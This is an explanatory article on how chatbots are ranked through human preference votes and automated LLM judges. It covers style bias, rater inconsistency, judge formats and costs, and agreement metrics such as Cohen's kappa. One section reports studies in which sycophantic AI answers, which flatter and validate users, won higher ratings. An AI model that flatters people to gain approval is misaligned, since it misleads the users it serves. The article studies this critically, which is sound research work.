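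Controlling for style changes some models' rankings a lot. When Zilinskas and colleagues turned on style control in Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th. The estimated effect of each style feature also depends on which other features are in the regression. A standard deviation of extra bold text raised the odds of winning by 27% when it was the only feature, by 19% alongside other formatting, and by 11% once the researchers added length and measures of language. Long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, so researchers can't tell from the votes how much each one contributes.

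They also cannot show whether the formatting distracted voters or helped them. An experiment could test this by giving people the same content in different layouts. The test in which lawyers saw lengthened versions of the weaker answers came close to this, but the rewriting may have changed more than length. Until someone separates the two explanations, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

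### Confidence and flattery

An early experiment suggested that a confident tone can hide mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) instructed models to write more or less assertively, then compared the errors that crowdworkers and experts found. The crowdworkers trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to notice factual errors in them. But asking for less assertive answers also increased the share with refusal errors from 3.5% to 24%, so people may have disliked the refusals rather than the lack of confidence.

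The more recent Arena votes show a smaller effect. Fradkin and colleagues found a slight penalty for tentative language and no reward for assertive language among equally accurate responses. This doesn't rule out the earlier result, because they didn't test whether an assertive tone makes voters overlook errors.

Newer experiments have tested flattery, or sycophancy, which includes agreeing with users and validating their actions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than the others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then picked one to continue with.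 Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggests that people may dislike bluntness more than they like flattery. Participants rated an AI instructed to be objective at 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and a strongly sycophantic one at 4.47. But the ordinary assistant's ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions. An ordinary assistant may already be so agreeable that more flattery does little to raise its ratings.

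Votes on real answers also show a weaker pattern than the experiments do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines Chatbot Arena and two other collections of human preferences. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The weaker pattern makes sense because some requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, contain little to agree with. A ranking based on requests for personal advice would probably reward flattery more than Arena's overall ranking does.

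### Votes without a settled opinion

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some responses don't express a preference at all. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of models on human preferences.) They begin with survey research from 1964, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. People may answer out of politeness or to avoid seeming ignorant. They may also form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the question brings to mind, and form a different one next time. If the same happens when people judge AI models, better ways of averaging responses won't help, because some responses contain no information about what people value.

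Ghafouri and colleagues looked for PRISM participants who had rated near-identical prompts and answers more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, the researchers classified 25 as reflecting no real preference and 14 as reflecting opinions formed on the spot.

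The evidence that people are inconsistent is sound, but the explanation is less certain. In all 44 cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the cases can't show how common missing preferences are. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified them partly by content. They counted an inconsistent rating of a greeting as a missing preference because they assumed that nobody has a stable opinion about greetings. But PRISM participants rated several answers to the same prompt together, so a participant could have rated the same greeting high next to poor replies and low next to better ones without changing their order of preference.

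The argument matters most if the errors lean in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a pattern in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent, which could explain part of the gap. Participants also rated harm rather than choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

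Purely random votes do little harm to a leaderboard. If 20% of votes were coin flips, a true win rate of 64% (a 100-point lead) would appear as 61% (a 79-point lead). The models would stay in the same order, but establishing that order would take more votes. Voters without a clear preference could do more harm, because they might choose whichever answer is longer or looks better. Their votes would consistently favor one style, and collecting more of them would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

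### Whose preferences count

Arena's voters choose to take part, and most don't identify themselves. Their prompts are varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest accounted for only about 1% of the total. But people who enjoy trying new chatbots may not ask the same things as a company's customers, and the same people who write the prompts also judge the answers.

PRISM recruited 1,500 people from many countries, including samples chosen to represent the populations of the UK and the US, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It also encouraged conversations about values and controversial topics, on which people are likely to disagree. Researchers can therefore use the data to examine whose preferences a ranking reflects, but PRISM has far fewer ratings than Arena has votes.

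Personal information did little to help predict people's choices. Chen and colleagues used a model of average tastes to predict which of two answers a PRISM participant would rate higher, and it was correct in 65.8% of cases. Adding demographic information and experience with AI lowered this by 0.55 percentage points. The most useful personal information was participants' comments on earlier answers, such as requests for shorter ones, but it added only 0.13 points. Participants still differed in how much they valued length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to measure each person's taste.

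Fradkin and colleagues estimate that differences in taste matter much more. Although the average Arena voter slightly prefers an answer with a table, 42% prefer one without. They estimate that 16% of voters give no weight to accuracy, though this figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. They then simulated voters with these tastes choosing among answers from ten models. For 53% of the simulated voters, the best single model differed from the one that was best on average.

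The two results differ partly because Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as if it came from a separate person. Someone who wants a table today and plain text tomorrow is therefore counted as two people with different tastes. Their simulation also assumes that each person's tastes stay the same from prompt to prompt, so it probably overstates how much lasting tastes matter.

A single ranking can completely hide lasting differences between people's preferences. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Another population has ten equal groups, each of which has a, b or c as its favourite and places f fourth. In both populations, every model beats each model after it in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. The Bradley-Terry ranking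 is therefore the same for both, and no number of votes would tell them apart unless the site knew which votes came from the same person.

Now suppose everyone tries the top three models. Everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the first find only the three models they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues would prevent this with a rule called local stability, which says that no more than 1/k of users may prefer the same excluded model to every model in the top k. The top three break this rule in the first population because 40% of people, more than a third, prefer f to all of them.

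To see whether this could happen on Arena, they simulated voters using its 2025 data on 20 leading models and 20 prompt categories. Each category had a typical ranking, and individual voters' rankings varied around it. When voters stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry top four and top five both broke the rule. With more individual variation only the top five did, and with a lot of variation none of the lists did. Because the groups came from prompt categories, the simulation is better evidence that models suit different tasks than that people disagree about the same task.

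Haghtalab and colleagues also propose a ranking method that kept every list stable in the simulation. It needs several comparisons from each person, chosen partly based on that person's earlier answers. Arena collects so few votes per person that it would have to change how it collects them to use this method. Separate rankings for coding, writing and other tasks are easier to produce, but each would still average the votes of people who ask for the same thing and want different answers.

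## How does an automated judge stand in for the voters?

An automated judge lets a developer compare dozens of versions of a model before release, without waiting for thousands of people to vote on each. In 2024, one verdict from a judge cost about two cents. The ranking depends on the prompts, the judge, the form of its verdicts and the rule that turns them into scores. Researchers can bring the verdicts closer to people's by rewording the instructions, combining several judges or training one on human ratings, but some of the gains are small.

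### Three judge formats

Zheng and colleagues describe three formats for automated judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a correct solution, which it can use for either comparing or scoring.

Single-answer grading needs the fewest calls to the judge model, but its scores may not reflect small differences between two good answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

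Reference answers help an automated judge with questions that have a right answer. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 correctly answered $280 when given only the question. When it had to judge answers of $115 and $295, it picked $295, and its own working added 100, 90 and 90 to make 295. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary instructions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases.

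Instructing GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging cut the failures to 6, but the model often copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. Zheng and colleagues then had it solve each question separately and put that solution into the judging prompt as a reference, which cut the failures to 3. The test was small and the judge dates from 2023. The method is also little help in judging a travel blog post, which has no correct solution.

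### From prompt to recorded verdict

In one example, an automated judge compares two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B. Its prompt contains the question, GPT-3.5's answer labelled A and Vicuna's labelled B. The judge is instructed to consider qualities including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and to ignore the answers' order and length. It must also explain its choice briefly and finish with a code for A, B or a tie, which a program then reads.

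GPT-4 picked GPT-3.5's answer as more detailed because it covered dress code and language. When the program called GPT-4 again with the answers swapped, it picked Vicuna's answer as more detailed because it covered forms of address and eye contact. An answer wins only if the judge picks it in both orders, so this comparison counts as a tie.

Zheng and colleagues consider explanations an advantage of automated judges. Each explanation here correctly identifies features of the answer the judge chose, but the two support opposite verdicts. An explanation can therefore be accurate about an answer without being the reason the judge picked it.

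A cheaper alternative is to make one call with the answers in random order. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. With one call in random order, the better answer wins 77.5% of the time. Making two calls, one in each order, and counting ties as half-wins gives the same average score, because each call is worth half a point. Random order covers twice as many prompts for the same money, so it suits a large ranking. The swap rule is more useful to someone who needs to rely on a single verdict.

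### The four components and their costs

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide an automated preference benchmark into four components: the prompts, the judge, the form of the verdict and the scoring rule. They had 12 judges rank the same 18 models in different ways and compared the results with Arena's July 2024 ranking.

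The form of the verdict has the largest effect on the number of calls. With m prompts and n models, the calls for 500 prompts and 18 models are:

| Form of verdict | Formula | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every answer separately | mn | 9,000 |
| Compare 17 models with the 18th, in both orders | 2m(n − 1) | 17,000 |
| Compare every pair of models, in both orders | mn(n − 1) | 153,000 |

Marking is a good way to save money only if the judge is strong. On prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4o's marks produced a ranking that correlated with Arena's at 0.96, slightly higher than the 0.94 from its comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, reached 0.93 with comparisons but only 0.69 with marks. Gao and colleagues found that weaker judges gave most answers nearly the same mark, so the averages hardly separated the models.

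The marks can also be turned into comparisons by counting the higher-marked answer to each prompt as the winner. On prompts from AlpacaEval, this raised Llama's correlation from 0.56 to 0.88, but on Arena-Hard's prompts it lowered the correlation for Mixtral, another open model, from 0.67 to 0.27.

For most strong judges, comparing every model with one baseline worked about as well as comparing all pairs of models. Stronger baselines, however, tended to produce worse rankings. One likely reason is that a very strong baseline beats weak models on almost every prompt, which leaves few prompts to tell those models apart.

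All 12 judges came closer to Arena's ranking with Arena-Hard's prompts than with AlpacaEval's when they compared answers directly. For a fixed number of judge calls, Gao and colleagues recommend using more prompts rather than making more comparisons on each prompt.

The scoring rule can matter a lot for marks, as Llama's rise from 0.56 to 0.88 shows, but it made little difference for direct comparisons, where Bradley-Terry scores and plain win rates put the models in almost the same order. This follows from the design, because when every model meets every other equally often, no model benefits from weak opponents, and a model with more wins than another also gets a higher Bradley-Terry score.

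### AlpacaEval: one baseline and a win rate

AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 instructions, chosen to represent what people asked in a public demonstration of Alpaca, a chat model from 2023. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the procedure:

1. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all 805 instructions.
2. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads each pair of answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better.
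3. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100.

If the probabilities on three instructions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the win rate is 60%. Converting each to a win or a loss would give 67% and hide the difference between a clear win and a narrow one. A model that matches the baseline scores 50%, which makes the number easy to interpret, but it only compares the model with GPT-4 Turbo. Alpaca-7B had a win rate of 2.6%, the equivalent of 21 wins in 805, so its score depends on very few prompts.

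The benchmark is still in use. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models with preferences, tests its models on version 2.0 with the same 805 instructions and reports both the plain win rate and the length-adjusted win rate.

### Arena-Hard: difficult prompts and fitted scores

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from people's conversations on Arena but selects them automatically. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.

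GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt against seven criteria: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt earned one point for each criterion it met. Li and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five. They then randomly picked 250 of the more than 500 remaining topics and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500 prompts.

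In a check of 200 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the majority vote of three other language models 85.6% of the time. This shows that language models apply the criteria in similar ways, but no people took part in the check.

Once the prompts are ready, testing a model takes four steps:

1. The model answers all 500 prompts, and the judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.
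2. The judge first writes its own solution, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other.
3. A second call swaps the answers, for a total of 1,000 verdicts per model.
4. A program fits Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts on all models, converts them into win rates against the baseline, and estimates the uncertainty by resampling.

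The five-point scale gives more weight to clear wins and losses. In the conversion Gao and colleagues describe, a strong preference counts as six wins, a slight one as two, and a tie as one win for each side. A model with two narrow wins and one heavy loss therefore has four wins and six losses. In their tests, this extra detail did not improve agreement with Arena's ranking. With GPT-4o as judge and the same baseline, five-point verdicts correlated with that ranking at 0.92 and simple choices at 0.95.

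The filter makes models easier to tell apart. Li and colleagues applied it to another collection of conversations and compared the filtered prompts with 250 chosen at random. The confidence intervals of 86.7% of model pairs did not overlap with the filtered prompts, compared with 75.6% with the random ones.

But the filter also changes what the benchmark measures. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored high on its criteria, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may favour technical subjects. A ranking based on the first version is therefore weak evidence of how well models give advice or write creatively, the open-ended tasks that most need a preference benchmark.

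Version 2.0 partly addresses this problem. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code, it has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as the judges. The first version's results remain available in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, which contains GPT-4's verdicts on 72 models. Scores from the two versions can't be compared because both the prompts and the judge have changed.

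Arena also selects prompts by difficulty for rankings based on human votes. Its "hard" category includes about a third of all prompts, and the Expert ranking it launched in November 2025 includes only 5.5%.

### What two cents a verdict buys

Li and colleagues put the cost of testing one model on Arena-Hard at $20, or two cents for each of 1,000 calls, at 2024 prices. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. The table assumes two minutes per human vote and 500 prompts per job. The judge reads every pair of answers in both orders, while a person reads each pair once.

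| Job | Judge calls | Cost of calls | Human votes | Voters' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one new model with a baseline | 1,000 | $20 | 500 | 17 hours |
| Compare 20 versions of a model with a baseline | 20,000 | $400 | 10,000 | 333 hours |
| Compare all 153 pairs of 18 models | 153,000 | $3,060 | 76,500 | 2,550 hours |

If voters earned $20 an hour, the first job would cost about $330, nearly 17 times as much as the judge. With lawyers at $200 an hour, it would cost $3,300. Arena doesn't pay its voters, but it gives them free access to the models.

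The price also depends on the judge. Gao and colleagues list OpenAI's 2024 prices for batched requests as $5 per million input tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, $1.25 for GPT-4o and $0.075 for GPT-4o mini. They estimate $0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, but this covers only electricity, not the four graphics processors that run the model.

Automation also makes the benchmark cheap to build. Checking 200,000 prompts of about 250 tokens each means processing 50 million tokens, which cost $500 at GPT-4 Turbo's full price of $10 per million. Li and colleagues contrast this with GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written science questions that cost more than $120,000. The two costs aren't directly comparable, though, because GPQA's experts also supplied the correct answers.

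Extra calls to the judge reduce random error but not consistent bias. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, or 16 points on Arena's scale. Halving that error takes 2,000 prompts and costs $80. But if the judge consistently overstates the win rate of one developer's models by three percentage points, adding prompts won't correct it.

### Better instructions and panels of judges

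The easiest way to make a judge agree more with people is to change its instructions. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check whether answers to factual questions contained the correct answer. They measured its agreement with human annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52 without examples in the prompt and 0.63 with them. It rose to 0.73 when they also told GPT-4 not to overthink. The same instruction made GPT-3.5 a much worse judge, so instructions need to be tested on each judge separately.

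Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to their prompt, which raised the share of pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders from 65% to 77.5%. They kept the shorter prompt because the longer one made each call four times as expensive, and because more consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate.

Another approach is to combine several judges. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than one judge.

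Verga and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). On Arena-Hard's prompts, the panel's ranking correlated with Arena's at 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone, and the panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Haiku and GPT-3.5 each reached 0.883 alone, so most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4, and only 0.034 came from combining the judges.

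Li and colleagues found a similarly modest gain when they combined two strong judges. The correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.932 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, 0.952 when Gemini 1.5 Pro was, and 0.965 when the two were combined.

### Training a judge

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B on Arena votes in 2023, with promising but preliminary results. In *FairJudge* (2026), Yang, Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in three stages. The model first learned from about 16,000 judging records, which included criteria, reasoning and a verdict. The second stage taught it to keep its verdict when only the order, length or formatting of the answers changed. The third rewarded it for giving consistent verdicts whether it scored answers separately or compared them.

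On a test set with human labels, the model's agreement rate rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, above the 72.8% of a Qwen model nine times its size. Leaving out any one stage lowered the result by one to three points. However, the training records came from earlier automated judging, not directly from human votes, so the model may have become a more careful judge without learning much about what people in particular prefer.

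Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning*, did train on human ratings, but changed far less of the model. A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers. The researchers put 32 extra lists, called a soft prompt, before the judge's ordinary input and adjusted only those numbers to make its output match people's ratings as closely as possible. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, this trains about 131,000 numbers and leaves billions unchanged. A company could therefore keep a separate small file for each group of raters or set of guidelines.

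Three people had each rated a shopping chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Agreement improved for all four judges on all three qualities. The smallest judge's agreement on bias rose from −0.76 to 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance.

Such large gains partly reflect how badly the judges had used the scale. One judge had partly reversed the scale for toxicity, and just flipping its marks raised its agreement from −0.54 to 0.39. Clearer instructions also helped a lot in some cases. When a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge received the full guidelines written for the human raters, its agreement on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76 without any training, though the soft prompts did even better.

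The tuned 9-billion-parameter judge also beat two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three qualities. But Janusko and colleagues gave the OpenAI models only the short instructions, so the full guidelines might have narrowed the gap. They also trained each judge twice and reported the better run after seeing the test results. Because people marked replies one at a time, the study doesn't show how much soft prompts would help a judge predict votes between two answers.

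### Imitating one person

All of these methods try to match a group's ratings. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict individual people's choices. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option. For each person and task, 40 judgments were used as examples in the judge's prompt and 60 were used to test it. The judge first predicted whether the person had a preference, then which answer they preferred.

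Across all 64 setups, the examples raised average accuracy on harmlessness by 2.8 percentage points to 48.0%, and on helpfulness by 1.4 points to 51.0%. Examples from someone else worked less well, so some of the gain came from information about the particular person.

The best results came from adding people's spoken explanations of their choices. With eight explained examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose by 9.9 points to 58.1% for harmlessness and by 5.8 points to 55.8% for helpfulness. He et al. chose this setup after seeing the results, so a new test would probably show smaller gains. Records of clicks and reading time, which are much easier to collect, often made the predictions worse.

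PersonaJudge was not significantly more accurate than always guessing each person's most frequent choice. When a person disagreed with the majority, it was right only about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among three options. People who often disagreed with others were harder to predict, as were those who often chose "neutral", especially on helpfulness.

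## How closely do judges agree with people?

Strong judges pick the same answer as a person about as often as two people agree with each other. This has been the main argument for using them since 2023. However, they agree with people most when one model is much better than the other. A judge can also match nearly all individual votes and still rank two models in the wrong order.

### The study behind "over 80% agreement"

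The figure comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench. GPT-4 and the recruited voters, called experts in the study, compared answers from the same six models. The agreement rate is the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen expert give the same verdict on a comparison. A GPT-4 verdict that changed when the answers swapped positions counted as a tie. The table shows the results for the first turn of each conversation.

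| | GPT-4 and an expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ties counted as verdicts | 66% of 1,343 comparisons | 63% of 721 |
| Ties left out | 85% of 859 comparisons | 81% of 479 |

The claim of "over 80%" refers to the second row, which leaves out 484 of the 1,343 comparisons (36%) because GPT-4, the expert or both declared a tie. The two rows imply that GPT-4 and the expert agreed on only about a third of the comparisons left out. Two experts agreed with each other no more often on the comparisons left out of their second-row figure.

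Leaving out ties can also make a weak judge look strong. Zheng and colleagues had three judges compare answers from about 3,000 Arena battles.

| Judge | Agreement with voters, ties counted | Agreement, ties left out | Share of comparisons left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude (first version) | 53% | 84% | 52% |

GPT-3.5 and Claude changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers was swapped, so more of their comparisons became ties and were excluded. Without those comparisons, they look almost as good as GPT-4.

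Researchers still report agreement rates both with and without ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, pairs of judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time with ties and 82% to 91% without. The study compares these rates with the 63% and 81% for MT-Bench's experts. But people may agree more or less about emotional support than about MT-Bench's questions, so the 2023 MT-Bench figures are a poor basis for comparison.

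GPT-4 could agree with experts more often than they agreed with each other without being a better judge. It would only need to pick the more popular answer slightly more often than each expert does. Suppose each expert picks the answer most people prefer 90% of the time. If experts differ from the majority independently, two of them agree 82% of the time. A judge that picks the popular answer 94% of the time agrees with each expert 85% of the time.

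Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4's explanations to experts who had disagreed with it. The experts found its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. They may have noticed something they had missed, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them.

### Agreement is lowest for similar models

Excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench ranged from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. An overall agreement rate therefore depends on which models the researchers included. For example, a judge might agree with people on 95% of comparisons between unequal models and 70% of those between similar ones. Its overall rate would be 85% if 60% of the comparisons were between unequal models, but 70% if all of them were between similar ones.

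The lower figure applies to the top of a leaderboard, where models are nearly level, and to a developer choosing between two versions of one model.

An agreement rate of 70% doesn't necessarily mean the judge is worse than a person, since people probably also disagree with each other more when the models are similar. To find out, researchers need to know how often people agree with each other on the same pairs of models.

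### Correcting for chance

Two raters who both usually pick the stronger model will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people and a judge each compare models A and B on 100 prompts. Chance agreement is how often their verdicts would match if each kept the same overall share of each verdict but assigned the verdicts to prompts at random.

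| | People pick A | Judge picks A | Agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge always picks A | 80 | 100 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Unequal models | 80 | 80 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| Equal models | 50 | 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |

In the second row, for example, both pick A by chance in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both pick B in 4%. All three judges have the same agreement rate, but the verdicts of the judge in the first row provide no information about individual answers.

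Correcting for chance agreement can change which of two results looks better. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which compares models on prompts adapted to different kinds of user, judges agreed with each other 78% of the time and had a kappa of 0.39. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges agreed 73% of the time but had a higher kappa of 0.47. Both studies used Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters.

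Kappa depends on how often each verdict occurs, so the same judge can have a lower kappa when comparing models of unequal quality than when comparing models of equal quality. Kappa alone also doesn't show whether a judge that scores 0.47, say, is good enough to replace people.

### Could the judge take one person's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge agrees with a group of people about as well as each member of the group does. At least three people must label the same 50 to 100 items.

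Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe each vote on 100 pairs of answers. To compare the judge with Ann, the test counts how many of the other two people agree with the judge on each pair, and how many agree with Ann. If Ben, Chloe and the judge pick answer A and Ann picks B, the judge does better on that pair. In this example, the judge does better on 15 pairs, Ann does better on 20, and they tie on 65.

The judge is therefore at least as good as Ann on 80% of pairs, and Ann is at least as good as the judge on 85%. The judge falls short by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test allows it to fall short by a margin, ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 if the people are experts and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. The judge's shortfall is significantly below 0.2 but not significantly below 0.1, so the judge counts as beating Ann only if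 she is an expert.

The test repeats the comparison with Ben and with Chloe and corrects for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, which here means two of the three. As the example shows, a judge can "beat" someone who matches the group slightly better than it does.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets, including MT-Bench. With basic prompts, none passed on MT-Bench, not even GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 that Zheng and colleagues had tested. On average, GPT-4o did at least as well as the expert it was compared with on 77% of pairs. But each pair had votes from only about two people, so there was usually just one other vote to compare against. Even a good judge may fail with data this noisy, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the experts.

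The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which is rarely possible when each person in a large crowd gives only a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three people's labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The judge passes if it is statistically clear that disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by less than 10%. For example, if the people's alpha is 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

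With one standard prompt for each task, 18 judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set (35%). With the best of several prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 data sets. The data set mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about persuasiveness, where replacing one person with a judge cut alpha from 0.31 to between 0.01 and 0.18. A pass on one task is therefore weak evidence that the judge can replace people on another.

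### Judges that agree with themselves or each other

Having a judge score the same answers again is much cheaper than collecting human votes, but it can't show whether the judge agrees with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score each of 300 answers three times from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

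| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23 points | 10 points |

The people agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so human disagreement doesn't explain the judges' low correlations with them. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and both judges are small and out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current leading judges. They do show that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still agree poorly with people.

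Agreement between different judges is also weak evidence that they agree with people, because they may share faults. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of the eight judges predicted people's preferences less accurately than a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on human preferences.

### Why matching the votes can give the wrong ranking

Answer-level agreement means matching people's choices in individual comparisons, while model-level agreement means ranking models in the same order as people do. A judge with better answer-level agreement can produce a worse ranking. Suppose that people prefer model A to model B in 55 of 100 comparisons, and two judges repeat the comparisons. The first judge matches people in 90 comparisons but picks B in 10 where people picked A, so A gets only 45 wins and ranks below B. The second judge matches people in only 80 comparisons, but 10 of its errors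 favor A and 10 favor B, so A still gets 55 wins and ranks first.

| | Judge with random errors | Judge with one-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Reverses 20% of all verdicts | Turns 12% of A's wins into losses |
| A's 55 wins that stay wins | 44 | 48.4 |
| A's 45 losses that become wins | 9 | 0 |
| A's reported win rate | 53% | 48% |
| Agreement with the votes | 80% | 93% |

The judge with random errors ranks A first, as the voters did. The other judge agrees with far more of the votes but ranks B first, because all of its errors count against A.

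If w is A's true win rate, and the judge reverses a share a of A's wins and a share b of A's losses, the reported win rate is

w(1 − a) + (1 − w)b

When a and b are equal, A's distance from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2a. In the example, this factor is 0.6, so a 5-point gap becomes 3 points. As with random votes, this makes the gap harder to detect but can't change the order, as long as the judge reverses less than half of the verdicts. By the earlier formula, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes about 2,200 decisive comparisons, compared with about 780 for a 5-point gap. More comparisons can make up for random errors but can't correct errors that favor one side.

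Automated judges can differ systematically from people. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users of a voting site compared complete data analyses, and three judges then compared 500 of the same pairs. People chose the analysis with more figures 13 percentage points more often than the judges did on average, while the judges more often favoured analyses with more tool calls and more generated files. These judges will consistently underrate a model that produces more figures than its rivals.

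Developers can't safely choose a judge by its answer-level accuracy alone. Gao and colleagues ranked 12 judges by how often each matched people's choices on single comparisons, then by how well each reproduced the human ranking of models. The two rankings of the judges differed substantially, even when the prompts, models and human votes were the same.

### How well automated benchmarks match Arena

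Studies usually report model-level agreement as a rank correlation between an automated benchmark and Arena. Early correlations were around 0.95 for the standard versions of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, according to Gao and colleagues. But a correlation can be high because strong models are easy to rank above weak ones.

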